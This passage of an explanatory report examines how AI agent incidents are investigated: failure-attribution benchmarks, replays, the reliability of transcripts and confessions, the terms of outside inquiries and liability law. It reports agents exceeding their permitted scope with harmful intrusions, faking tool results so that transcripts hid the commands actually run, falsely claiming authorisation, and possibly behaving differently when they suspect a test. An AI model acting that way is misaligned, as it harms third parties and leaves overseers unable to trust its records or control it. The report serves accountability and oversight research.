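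Researchers have tried to automate the search for an incident's cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark for their paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains records of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and used a but-for test to find the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success.

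The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best figure for finding the decisive step was only 14.2%. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West and colleagues (2025) improved on step-finding by having a model reason explicitly about what would have happened if each suspect step had been corrected. They found the right step in 47.5% of the automatically generated cases, up from 16.7%, and in 29.3% of the harder, hand-built ones, up from 12.1%.

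These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. The benchmark measures agreement with annotators, who had to imagine the corrected run rather than observe it. It also covers failed tasks, and in a case like Opus 4.7's, asking which step made the task fail could give a completely different answer from asking which step went beyond what the agent was allowed to do.

Replays are more direct, but Anthropic usually replayed only a few turns, with another model simulating the tool results. The replayed model also reads everything it has supposedly done so far, which may push it to continue. In the scope experiment, a few turns of the model's own activity weakened the effect of a clear reminder.

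Full simulations avoid the inherited history. In one, Anthropic recreated a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true this time. A similar problem affects the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested.

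### How far can investigators trust the record?

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't always show why the model acted. Anthropic says that in July it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic examined the model's internal workings, it found signals that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation. These signals may reflect doubts that the model didn't write down, but the tool that translates them into words can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

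An apology or confession after the event is worse evidence, because it depends heavily on how the model is asked. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to enter the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told its answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't see. The confessions that agents made to PocketOS's founder and to Summer Yue should be treated with the same caution.

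The record can also be wrong. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while another ran. Setting up a fake left visible traces, but the fakes that the investigators noticed were small tests. A more careful fake would be harder to spot, so they couldn't rule out having missed some.

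Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agents' activity, partly because of resets. To estimate how much, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Comparing two records in this way is valuable because a single agent would have had to alter both consistently to avoid detection.

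Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. This created another weakness. The model produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

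### The terms of outside investigations

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two, but invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data, and they revised their report substantially each time. They interviewed nine researchers, and their final data included about 1,300 transcripts, up from about 285 at first. Neither METR nor Redwood Research took payment for the investigation.

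The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, such as which models took part, what the agents did and whether they tried to conceal it. It excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't replay its decisions with one factor changed. Their report therefore gives strong evidence of what happened and what the agents wrote about it, but the explanation of how the behaviour arose still rests mostly on OpenAI's own account.

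OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. The investigators could say whether important material had been removed, and they report that none was, except where the text marks it. One of the marked redactions concerns how the internal model was trained.

Anthropic's agreement with METR looks broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks from early September, with an option to extend. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December. Terms can also differ between projects at the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

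According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

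Such investigations still depend on the company's consent. Some critics of the OpenAI investigation want a law that would require companies to give investigators access after a severe incident and let the investigators control their own report, much as air-accident investigators do. This would remove the suspicion that the company had chosen the questions. Investigators would also have to protect sensitive information, since an accurate account of an intrusion may help someone repeat it.

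### What law and contracts settle

Legal responsibility requires more than a but-for cause. In a typical negligence claim, the injured party also has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. Irregular's environment and Anthropic's prompt could both be but-for causes of the same intrusion, and a court could find either company, both or neither negligent.

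An AI agent can't itself be held liable for the harm it causes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. Similarly, under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that somebody else was at fault, so the law doesn't settle whether a developer, a testing partner or a user is liable.

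The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, which could matter a great deal for agents. The directive covers lost data only if it wasn't used professionally. A person whose agent erased the family photographs might therefore have a claim, while a business in PocketOS's position would need another legal basis for one.

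Criminal law fits these incidents less well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer intrusion, generally requires that someone intentionally or knowingly accessed a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would have to find a person who knew of or intended the unauthorised access, and in the Anthropic incidents no person appears to have known about the access until months later.

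Contracts can settle in advance who bears a loss, for instance by capping what a cloud company owes a customer whose data disappears. They usually can't take away the rights of parties who didn't sign them, such as the security vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered. But a contract can make fault much easier to establish. Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to verifying the network settings before every evaluation, confirming that each task is solvable, stating the scope in the prompt and monitoring runs live. If a partner skipped a check it had agreed to perform, Anthropic could cite the breach without first proving what the model believed.
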